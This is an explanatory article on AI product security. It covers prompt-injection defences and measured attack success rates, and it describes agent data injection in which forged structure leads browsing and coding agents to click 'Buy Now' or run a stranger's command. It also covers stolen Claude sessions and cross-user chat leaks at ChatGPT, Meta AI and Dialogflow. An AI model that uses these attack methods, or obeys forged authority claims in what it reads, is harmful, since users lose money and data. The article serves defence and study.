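Most other defences work on the model or on the text it reads. Developers train the model to disregard instructions in retrieved text, run a classifier to detect suspicious text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted content. These measures are easy to add to an existing product and still allow the assistant to act on what it reads, but they only reduce the chance that the model will obey an attacker.

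Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 such defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, often against fixed collections of known attacks. Attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study did not test CaMeL, and five of CaMeL's ten authors took part in it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

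Training can also have side effects. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injection. In one test, the user asked only for a task such as a summary, but the emails claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. The original model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. In another test, on 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but the original flagged 89.8% of the attacks to the user and SecAlign only 54.6%.

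Two of Meta's classifiers did no better when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested them on telling emails with a false claim of authority from nearly identical emails without one. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The test was hard for a filter because the classifiers were given only the email and not what the user had authorised, but it shows that a filter trained on phrases like "ignore all instructions" is of little use against a politely worded false claim.

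### Injection success rates in 2026

Developers have nevertheless made the models much harder to hijack. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from April 2026. When the model operated a computer, a single attempt to hijack it succeeded 0.43% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In the browser tests, attackers breached one of 148 environments (0.68%), compared with 80.41% for Opus 4.6.

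In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported a similar figure from the card for Claude Fable 5. An adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against the model as a coding agent in 0.41% of cases, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

The meaning of such a rate depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

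$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.41% per attempt would give an attacker about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. If 0.41% were instead the share of scenarios the attacker broke after 200 attempts at each, the model would be close to immune in that test. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model may resist every version of one idea. Still, the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can send a new email every day.

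The April and June figures describe older models, and Anthropic's later cards report further progress. On 1 September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic tested injection again for Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that model's card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

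Comparing developers is harder. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no success rates by type of agent or over repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates.

Tests by outside researchers show that attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them and try again. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 control of an email assistant and had a second copy of the same model write the attacks. Fixed emails made the assistant send an unauthorised message in 0.67% of cases. When the attacking copy could revise its emails, in up to three series of 15 attempts, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

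| Tested system | Source | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer | *Section 8*, April 2026 | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, email assistant | Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026 | Fixed emails | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, email assistant | Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026 | Up to 45, with revision | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5, writing code | Digital Applied, June 2026 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
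| GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo | Choi and colleagues, July 2026 | 935 fixed attacks | 0.2% |
| Several agents, five models, no CaMeL | Peters-Gill and colleagues, October 2026 | Benchmark attacks | 12.9% |

The rows come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the models. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the most informative pair because they compare the same assistant with and without an attacker who revises the attack.

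### Why injection may be impossible to eliminate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data is too simple. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Many legitimate emails also contain requests, and whether the assistant should act on this one depends on whether the approval is real.

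They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may flow. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these. An agent that believes every claim about them will carry out attacks, but rejecting every claim would make it refuse genuine requests too.

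The proof compares two situations. In the first, the approval is real and the refund is right. In the second, an attacker has forged the approval, and everything the agent can observe is the same. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability $p$ in both:

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{genuine})+P(\text{pay}\mid\text{forged})=(1-p)+p=1$$

An agent that pays only 1% of forged payment requests must also refuse 99% of genuine ones that look the same. A better model cannot avoid this, because nothing the agent observes distinguishes the forged requests from the genuine ones.

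The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not show that such a pair of situations always exists. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent looks up the approval in the finance department's records, it sees different things in the two situations, and the proof no longer applies. They mention such records as a remedy, along with cryptographic proof of the sender's identity and asking the user. But they think each check covers only part of what an attacker could invent, and that pairs an agent cannot tell apart will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

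The experiment is weaker evidence against CaMeL than the figure of 96.7% suggests, because the user in these scenarios had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The most common successful trick was a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to permit the reply. The emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Given a request for a summary, however, CaMeL's privileged model would write a plan with no sending step, and only the quarantined model would see the forged permission. The attack should then fail however convincing the email is, and leaving out the sending step would not block anything the user had asked for.

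The argument is stronger when the user delegates a decision. Suppose she asks the assistant to read her legal correspondence and confirm receipt of any finalised contracts. The plan needs a branch that sends a reply, and the emails determine whether the program takes it. An attacker can claim that a draft is final. A policy may still limit who gets the reply and what it contains, but CaMeL cannot verify that the contract is final.

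Users can reduce the risk even without CaMeL by setting clear limits. In another experiment, an email from a colleague asked for both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

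### Agent data injection

Choi and colleagues describe agent data injection, an attack that makes untrusted data look like trusted data and needs no injected instructions. For example, an email service supplies the sender's address, which the recipient's assistant can normally trust, but the sender writes the body. If a stranger writes a body that imitates the format in which the service delivers emails, the model may mistake part of it for a second email from a colleague.

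They express the difference from ordinary injection formally. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. The symbol $\|$ means that one text is embedded in another. An ordinary injection makes the model respond almost as if the attacker's text belonged to the instructions:

$$\text{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\,D_U\|D_A)\big)\approx\text{LLM}\big(I\|D_A,\,(D_T,D_U)\big)$$

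In agent data injection, the model responds almost as if the text belonged to the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\,D_U\|D_A)\big)\approx\text{LLM}\big(I,\,(D_T\|D_A,\,D_U)\big)$$

The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with false facts. In one demonstration, a user asked a browsing agent to summarise product reviews. One review imitated the description of a "Read More" button but used the internal number of the "Buy Now" button, so the agent clicked "Buy Now". In another, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from its maintainer, and coding agents ran the command it recommended. The attacks worked on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which acknowledged the reports.

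Asking the user for approval did not help much. The coding agents displayed a confirmation message before running the command, but the explanation beside it was based on the same misreading, so the user saw what looked like a sensible fix from the maintainer.

Choi and colleagues then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tested an agent that used GPT-5.2.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
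|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then carries out the plan | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the two models | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Adds labels and policies | 23.1% |
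| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of these defences, but that protection did not carry over to data injection. Separating the models halved the success rate of data injection. The remaining attacks succeeded because the quarantined model read the forged structure and returned wrong values, which the plan then used.

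Normal CaMeL should have caught many of these values by their labels, but a bug dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output, so the policy treated the value as clean. Choi and colleagues found the bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

Strict CaMeL also tracks data that influences an action without being copied into it. For example, if a plan sends a message only when an email contains the word "urgent", the email affects whether the message is sent, even though none of the email's words go into it. With this tracking, CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. Two other defences, random field names and Progent, kept task completion above 80% but let more than a fifth of the attacks through.

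### How defenders of separation can reply

The first reply is that agent data injection works because labels are missing or too coarse, and better labels would prevent it. Some fields in an email are trustworthy and others are not. A CaMeL plan can use ordinary code to read the sender's address from its field, and that code does not mistake text in the body for a new field. The plan then needs the quarantined model only for the body. This works for emails and calendar entries, but less well for web pages, where the structure is often unclear and strangers may have written any part.

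Defenders can reply that the impossibility argument doesn't rule out defences that work without detecting lies. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* quotes a principle from a paper on secure agent design: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. An assistant that follows this principle can prepare the refund and leave the payment to a person, or check the company's records, so it doesn't have to decide whether an approval is genuine. In the proof's terms, its designers have chosen a low $p$ for dangerous actions and accept that some genuine requests will have to wait.

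That is reasonable for bank transfers but a poor choice for routine replies, where the delay may do more harm than the occasional deception. The person who approves the payment can also be fooled by the same lie, as the confirmation messages in Choi and colleagues' tests showed. A useful confirmation would have to use the labels to show where the data actually came from, instead of repeating the model's account.

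The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, the loss from their multi-agent version tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest. Better models write better plans under the same restrictions. But these tests did not use data policies, so the much larger loss under strict tracking may not shrink.

There is also little evidence from real products. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks. Developers can build CaMeL around a model without changing it, so they don't need the provider's help. Users who connect their own choice of tools to an assistant don't have that control, and Willison still advises them to avoid the lethal trifecta altogether.

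## Stolen Claude login sessions in August 2026

CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so it cannot help when a thief takes over the user's session and writes the requests. In the last week of August 2026, Anthropic emailed some users of its chatbot Claude to tell them that someone had copied login sessions from their computers and was using up the service they had paid for.

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from that email, which recipients posted on Reddit. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces a long excerpt. The published text does not give the number of victims. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from the news site whose reporting Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* is based on.

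### From infected computers to drained accounts

Anthropic identified five infostealers on Windows computers (Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed) and a sixth, Atomic Stealer, on a few Macs. None was written to attack Claude. They usually arrive with an unofficial download or a malicious app. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one victim traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum.

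The computers may have been infected months before the sessions were misused. Anthropic told victims that their computers might have been infected for some time, and that an attacker now seemed to be picking the Claude sessions out of the collected data. According to the security company SOCRadar, operators in the stolen-data trade normally infect as many machines as they can, and buyers search the resulting "logs" (bundles of data, one per machine) for the accounts they want.

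The attacker then used the sessions to run work on the victims' accounts. Some victims saw their usage limit apparently refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that subscribers can turn on prepaid credits for use beyond what their plan includes, and an automatic reload that buys more credits when the balance runs low. If the reload is on, a thief's use can trigger new purchases. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes another scam, in which thieves bought gift subscriptions through hijacked Claude accounts with saved payment details.

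Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions, removed the saved payment methods and refunded the charges it had identified as unauthorised. Anthropic attributed the thefts to malware on customers' computers. This differs from a fault on a provider's own servers, which can expose users even if their computers are clean.

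Attackers can resell stolen access. Engadget cites research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that traced hijacked accounts to "transfer stations". These are API relays that pool stolen credentials and sell access well below the retail price. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found illicit sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%, though some exploit free trials instead of stolen accounts. Anthropic's email does not make clear whether the August attacker was selling the access or using it.

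### Why Claude didn't ask for a password or a second factor

The victims had already passed the login checks when the malware copied their cookies, so the attacker only had to load the cookies into another browser. Claude's server then responded as it would to the account's owner.

Claude has no password of its own. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* tells users to log back in through Google or a link sent to their email address. A second factor on the Google or email account makes it harder to start a new session but has no effect on one that already exists. According to the security company Gridinsoft, the victim with the pirated game used Google sign-in with a second factor, and the attacker still got in.

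A service could notice when a session suddenly moves to another country or kind of device. To avoid detection, criminals use "anti-detect" browsers, which can load stolen session data and send traffic through a proxy so that it seems to come from a plausible place. Anthropic detected the misuse, but its email doesn't explain how, and the attacker had already used some of the accounts by then.

### What else a stolen session opens

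Anthropic's email, as published, mentions only stolen usage, which was probably the motive. But a stolen session also lets the thief open the user's old chats, which may contain source code, contracts or medical questions. If the user has connected other accounts to the assistant, the thief may be able to ask it to search those too.

*How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions*, by the browser-security company LayerX, describes browser extensions that offered to organise chats or download voice recordings while copying the user's ChatGPT session credential. With that credential, the operator could reach the user's whole chat history and connected services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

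LayerX found the same mechanism in 15 of the 16 extensions. After a user installed one from an official store, it placed a script in the ChatGPT page, where the script ran alongside the page's own code. The script replaced the function that the page uses to send requests, and copied the credential from the authorisation header of any request that had one. A second script sent the credential to the operator's server. The extensions did not need an infostealer or a flaw in ChatGPT.

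The campaign was small. The 16 extensions had about 900 installations in total, and one extension accounted for 605 of those. LayerX published early, hoping to stop the campaign before it grew, and gives no example of a victim whose account the operator misused. One of the extensions had a "Featured" badge, and SecurityWeek reported that all 16 were still available in the stores on 26 January 2026.

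Two other extensions, which researchers discovered in December 2025, had more than 900,000 downloads. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), they collected conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They exposed far more people than the 16 extensions LayerX identified, but a stolen session lets a thief act as the user, not just read conversations.

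### Okta's study of one log dump

Sellers of stolen logs give some away to attract subscribers. On 2 August 2026, a channel on the messaging app Telegram released 7 gigabytes of logs from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta, a company that sells login and identity services, searched them for credentials to AI services and counted how many had not yet expired.

| Provider | Distinct session credentials | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines |
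|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 (50%) | 26 |

OpenAI is missing from the table because its login credentials use a different format. Okta found 2,937 credentials in that format and attributes most of them to OpenAI.

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held session credentials related to AI. This is true only if Google's credentials are counted as AI-related. Google uses one login for all its services, so a Google cookie shows that the machine's owner had a Google account, but not that they used Gemini, Google's AI model. Anthropic's cookies, which are better evidence of AI use, were on about 7% of the machines.

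Okta also found 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, but none for Anthropic. Programs use these keys to call a model without a person logging in, and developers often leave them in plain text in a settings file. A stolen key can cost the victim more than a stolen chatbot session. In a separate case that Okta cites, one stolen key cost an organisation that tests AI $600,000 in credits.

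This evidence does not show how common session theft is among Claude users. The dump covers only infected computers, and the sellers chose which logs to give away. They may have kept the most valuable ones for paying customers, or included old logs that buyers had already searched. Some unexpired credentials may also have stopped working because the user logged out or the provider cancelled them. Nothing connects this dump to the attacker in Anthropic's case. Remus, the infostealer in Okta's example, is not among the six that Anthropic named.

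Okta recommends its own product for detecting stolen sessions, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as large. But the counts do support the narrower conclusion that anyone on that channel could get more than a hundred apparently valid Claude sessions for free, without infecting any computers.

Infostealer developers have noticed the demand. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) reported in November that Aoki, an infostealer discovered in October, puts the sessions it steals from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services into a separate folder, so buyers no longer have to search for them. Some infostealers also take the files that AI agents keep on a computer, including prompt histories.

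### Revoking the session

The most direct response to a stolen session is to revoke it, which makes the server reject the credential wherever someone uses it. Changing the password does not necessarily revoke the session. Gridinsoft advises victims to separately change or cancel the password, the session, the permissions given to connected apps and any API keys.

The victim with the pirated game had already changed passwords when Anthropic's warning arrived. This is one person's account on Reddit, but it fits the way sessions work. A new password stops a thief from logging in with the old one, but this thief had stolen a session that was already logged in.

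A Claude user can sign out everywhere from the settings page on the web, but not from the mobile apps. The user removes authorisations for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, one by one from a separate list. Anthropic describes its sign-out as immediate, whereas OpenAI's *How do I log out of all of my devices?* warns that other sessions may last up to 30 minutes after the user logs out.

Victims have to both sign out and remove the malware. If the malware stays, it can steal the new cookie at the next login on the same computer. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that cookies the malware has already copied still work after it is removed. Advice on the order varies. Anthropic told victims to remove the malware first, then secure their email account and change the passwords saved in their browsers, and only then add a payment card again. Gridinsoft recommends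 starting by signing out everywhere from a clean device. Anthropic had already ended the stolen sessions of the people it wrote to, so the two recommendations differ less than they seem to. Someone who discovers a theft without such an email should sign out first, since the thief can keep using the account during a malware scan.

It can be hard to know whether a computer is clean. The victim on Reddit had Claude find and disable the malware, which Windows Defender had missed. A commenter who claimed twenty years' experience in security testing advised wiping the machine, because such malware often installs copies that restore it.

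### Shorter sessions, spending caps and address lists

Expiry limits the damage when nobody notices the theft. Time limits probably explain why only 29% of the Anthropic credentials in Okta's dump were still unexpired, although the age of the logs also matters. A Claude web session lasts 28 days, but any action on the site restarts the 28 days. The published rule makes no exception for a thief's actions, so a thief may be able to keep the session alive indefinitely by using it regularly.

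According to Anthropic's *Configuring session security settings*, administrators of enterprise plans can require users to log in again after 7, 14 or 28 days, even if they have been active. For the Console, Anthropic's site for developers, the choices are 1, 3 and 7 days. If the limit is $T$ days and a thief copies the credential $s$ days after login, the copy works for at most $T-s$ more days. Shorter limits make users log in more often, and even a one-day limit leaves a thief plenty of time to download chats or use up an allowance.

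Some services issue credentials that last only minutes, and a longer-lived refresh credential that the browser uses to get new ones. This protects against a thief who gets only the short-lived credential, but an infostealer can take both.

Spending caps limit financial losses. Claude users choose a monthly limit when they turn on extra credits, and several providers let developers cap each API key. Kirk describes a software architect who received a bill for $25,000 of use he had not authorised. A cap would have reduced the bill, but a thief can still spend up to the limit and read whatever the account contains.

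An address allowlist makes the server accept requests only from known network addresses, such as those of a company's offices. A thief elsewhere then can't use a stolen session or key, even with an anti-detect browser and a proxy in the right country. This works well for a company server that calls a model from a fixed address, but less well for people who work from home or while travelling, unless the company sends all their traffic through its own network. An allowlist also doesn't stop an attacker who sends requests from an infected computer inside that network.

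### Binding the credential to a key

With all these measures, a session credential still works for whoever presents it. Sender-bound credentials prevent this. The user's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The server links the credential to the public key and accepts it only from a sender who proves they hold the private key.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define such a scheme for OAuth, a standard that lets an application use an account without learning its password. For each request, the application signs a new proof:

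$$\text{proof}=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(\text{method},\ \text{address},\ \text{time},\ \text{id},\ H(c),\ n\big)$$

Here $k$ is the private key. The method is the kind of request, the address is its destination, and the id is unique to this proof. $H(c)$ is a hash of the access credential $c$, and $n$ is an unpredictable value that the server may require. The server checks the signature with the public key linked to $c$. It also checks that the method and address match the request, so a thief who intercepts a proof cannot use it for a different kind of request or a different address.

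DPoP works well against an infostealer that copies only the credential, but less well against a script running inside the page, where LayerX's extensions put theirs. Even if the browser never reveals the private key, the script can use the page to sign with it. It can also prepare proofs dated in the future and send them out with the credential. The value $n$ is meant to prevent the use of such proofs, because the script cannot get in advance the value the server will require later. But the script can still make requests through the page while it is open, and Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defence against that except keeping hostile code out of the page.

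Device-Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) apply the same idea to browser cookies. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system, because malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies. DBSC therefore makes cookies expire quickly, though a stolen cookie still works elsewhere until then. To get a new cookie, Chrome has to sign a challenge from the server with a private key that cannot be exported from the security chip where it is stored.

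Google reports a "significant reduction" in session theft where it used an early version of DBSC, but gives no figure. In May 2026 it turned DBSC on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Google is rolling it out gradually on Macs. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that DBSC did nothing on his own Mac because Google had put his browser in a control group with the key service switched off.

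Each website also has to add support for DBSC on its servers, so protecting a Google account does not protect the separate cookie that Claude issues after a Google login. If the site, browser or hardware lacks support, the session continues with an ordinary cookie. This makes DBSC easy to introduce, but users may not know whether a particular session is protected.

### When the malware stays on the victim's machine

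Device-bound credentials do not stop malware that acts from the device. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), lists this among the attacks the standard is not meant to prevent. The malware cannot remove the private key from the device, but any program running as the user can probably have the security chip sign with it. The malware can then open chats, use the allowance and query connected accounts from the victim's computer, and send the results to the attacker.

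Malware that is already present when a session begins can interfere with the registration and bind the new session to a key that the attacker controls, which lets the attacker use the session from anywhere. It can also exploit logins through another company's account. Someone already logged in to Google can often enter another site without typing a password, so malware can imitate that step and register a session with its own key. The draft proposes that the second site accept only the key already bound to the Google session. Ackerman and colleagues list this among the features they are still developing. It would matter for Claude because many people log in through Google.

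DBSC still makes stolen sessions harder to use. In the August case, the attacker could take sessions from old logs and use them without contacting the infected machines again. If Claude's sessions had been bound to each device before it was infected, the copied cookies would soon have expired, and the attacker would have needed malware still running on each victim's computer to use the account. That is harder to do on a large scale and easier for security software to notice. Removing the malware would also have ended the attacker's access, unless the attacker had registered a session with another key.

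## Chats shown to the wrong user: ChatGPT in 2023 and later faults

A software fault can expose private chats to strangers even when nobody has stolen a cookie or infected a computer. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and explained later that week that the fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's servers to a database.

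### A reply left in a shared connection

The servers kept copies of user records in Redis, a fast database often used as a cache, to avoid querying the main database for every request. The library holds a pool of open connections to Redis. Each request borrows a connection, sends a query, reads the reply and returns the connection to the pool. Replies on a connection arrive in the order the queries were sent, and the library relies on that order to match each reply to its query.

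Suppose that Alice and Ben are both using ChatGPT.

1. The server asks Redis for Alice's record.
2. Something cancels the request after the question has gone out but before the server has read the reply.
3. The library puts the connection back in the pool, with Alice's reply still to come out of it.
4. Ben opens a page, and the server borrows the same connection to ask for Ben's record.
5. The first reply to come out is Alice's, so the server takes it for Ben's and shows it to him.

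Ben's record is now left over for the next person. OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, calls this an "off-by-one" error, in which each request gets the reply meant for the one before.

Most of these mix-ups did no harm. The server usually received a different type of data than it expected, so it stopped with an error and the user had to try again. The wrong record looked valid only when the types matched. The server did not compare the name on the record with the user's name.

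The flaw had gone unnoticed because requests were rarely cancelled. Then, at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI changed its server in a way that unintentionally caused many more cancellations.

### What leaked, and what OpenAI changed

Besides chat titles, a user may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation, if both were active at about the same time. OpenAI then found that the same fault had exposed billing details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., a subscriber who opened the page for managing a subscription might have seen another active subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type and expiry date, and the last four digits of the card number. The server also sent some subscription confirmation emails containing the card type and last four digits to the wrong people, but the fault never exposed full card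 numbers.

The often-repeated figure of 1.2% refers to Plus subscribers active in those nine hours whose payment details may have been visible, as a share of all Plus subscribers active in that period. It is not a share of all subscribers. OpenAI believed that the number whose details anyone actually saw was extremely low. It could not rule out a few earlier cases but had confirmed none.

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that each record returned by Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The check matters more for other services because it would catch a wrong record whatever caused the mix-up. OpenAI also searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right users, and improved its logging so it could tell if the fault came back.

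The library needed two rounds of fixes. The first dealt with pipelines, in which a program sends several commands together. Gentoo, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, noted at the time that a cancelled single command could still leave its reply behind. OSV's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023) covers this second flaw, which versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 fixed.

OSV gives the first flaw a severity of only 3.7 out of 10, partly because an attacker has little control over when it occurs. But the score describes the library in general and does not reflect what a particular company stores in Redis.

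### Why this was not a leak from the KV cache

The Redis cache and the KV cache both save work by keeping results for reuse. ChatGPT's Redis cache held account records as readable text, filed under a user. A KV cache holds only a model's key and value vectors, and a customer whose request hits another customer's entry sees just a faster reply.

Ben opened a page and saw Alice's data on it, without having to guess or time anything. He could not have chosen Alice as his victim, so such a fault is a poor way to spy on a particular person, but it can expose many people's data within a few hours.

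The defences also differ. Salting the KV cache's hashes would not have protected Alice, and OpenAI's new ownership check does not prevent timing attacks, because in a timing attack every reply goes to the customer who asked for it.

### Meta AI: the server did not check who owned a prompt

Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security-testing company AppSecure, found a more ordinary fault in Meta's chatbot and reported it on 26 December 2024. TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (2025) explains that when a logged-in user edited a prompt to get a new text or image, Meta's servers gave the prompt and its answer a number. Hodkasia watched the traffic between his browser and the server, changed the number in a request, and got back a stranger's prompt and answer.

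Meta's servers identified the logged-in user but did not check whether that user was allowed to read the prompt with the requested number. According to Hodkasia, the numbers were also easy to guess, so an attacker could have used a program to try one after another and collect prompts in bulk. Long random numbers would have made this impractical, but anyone who came across a prompt's number, for example in a log or a forwarded link, could still have read the prompt. To prevent that, the servers have to check permission on every request.

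Meta fixed the flaw on 24 January 2025, paid Hodkasia $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse. Bouman (2025), in *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users*, notes that nobody has said how long the flaw existed before then. The headline overstates the evidence, since Hodkasia is the only person known to have exploited the flaw.

Some users of Meta AI's separate app had meanwhile published conversations that they thought were private. Because these users had shared the chats themselves, a permission check would not have prevented the exposure.

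### Dialogflow CX: one chatbot's code could take over the others

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for customer service, banking and health care. In July 2026, Varonis' *Rogue Agent* described how someone who could edit one of a company's chatbots could take over others.

Dialogflow lets developers add Python code to a chatbot in what Google calls Code Blocks. Google ran this code in an environment shared by all such chatbots in the same cloud project. The researchers found that a Code Block could overwrite files there, including the one that ran all the chatbots' Code Blocks. A single Code Block could therefore carry out the attack by downloading an altered version of that file and replacing the original.

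From then on, the attacker's version ran whenever a chatbot in the project ran a Code Block. It could read the whole conversation so far and send it to an outside server. It could also make the chatbot display any text, such as a request to log in again, and then collect the password from the next message. Meanwhile, the attacker could restore the original Code Block so the developer's console looked normal. Google's logs did not record the overwritten file.

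Some customers had put a security perimeter around their project to stop data from leaving it. The shared environment was outside that perimeter and had open internet access, so the attack still worked.

The attacker needed permission to edit at least one chatbot that used Code Blocks. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that this limits the realistic attackers to a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account. The environment was shared only within a project, so a chatbot belonging to one Google customer could not reach another customer's chatbots in a separate project. The people at risk were members of the public who used the chatbots. Within a project, though, limiting someone's editing permission to one chatbot did not protect the others. If a company allowed a contractor to edit only one minor chatbot, the contractor's code would still have run alongside the code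 of the chatbot that handled payments.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Varonis knows of no exploitation before the patch, and a Google spokesperson gave a similar assurance in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*. These assurances are weaker than they would be for most flaws because the logs did not record the key step. Varonis recommends looking for unusual edits made to chatbots before the repair.

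### Three separate duties

A server has to determine who is sending a request, whether that person may read the requested record, and which reply belongs to which request. Authentication covers only the first. A thief can defeat authentication by copying a session credential from a user's computer, but it worked correctly in all three cases here.

| Fault | What the server failed to do | What it took to see another user's data |
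|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Match each reply to its request | Using ChatGPT at the wrong moment |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Check who owned the record | An account and a changed number |
| Dialogflow CX, 2025–26 | Keep one chatbot's code away from the others | Permission to edit one chatbot |

A service can meet one of these duties and still fail another. Meta could have kept every connection separate and still sent Hodkasia a stranger's prompt. In ChatGPT's case, the server requested a record that Ben was entitled to see, so a permission check before the request would have passed. The check OpenAI added works because the server applies it to the reply.

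Developers who connect models to tools can make the same kind of mistake as in 2023. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections. Its official TypeScript library had a flaw that could send one client's response to another when a developer used a single server object for several clients at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), published in February, rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. The advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* calls sharing the object a "natural but incorrect" way to build a simple server. Version 1.26.0 fixed the flaw. The entry does not establish that any company's users had data exposed.

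### Reports of foreign answers in 2025 and 2026

The clearest confirmed case since ChatGPT's is from 2025, when GitHub was offering Anthropic's models in its coding assistant, Copilot, partly through Google Cloud. On 23 September, several users reported answers unrelated to their prompts. GitHub investigated and told users that a fault in Google's proxy, which passes requests on to the model, had sent some answers to the wrong people since 10 August. The fault affected about 9.2 in every million answers that came through Google from the two models concerned.

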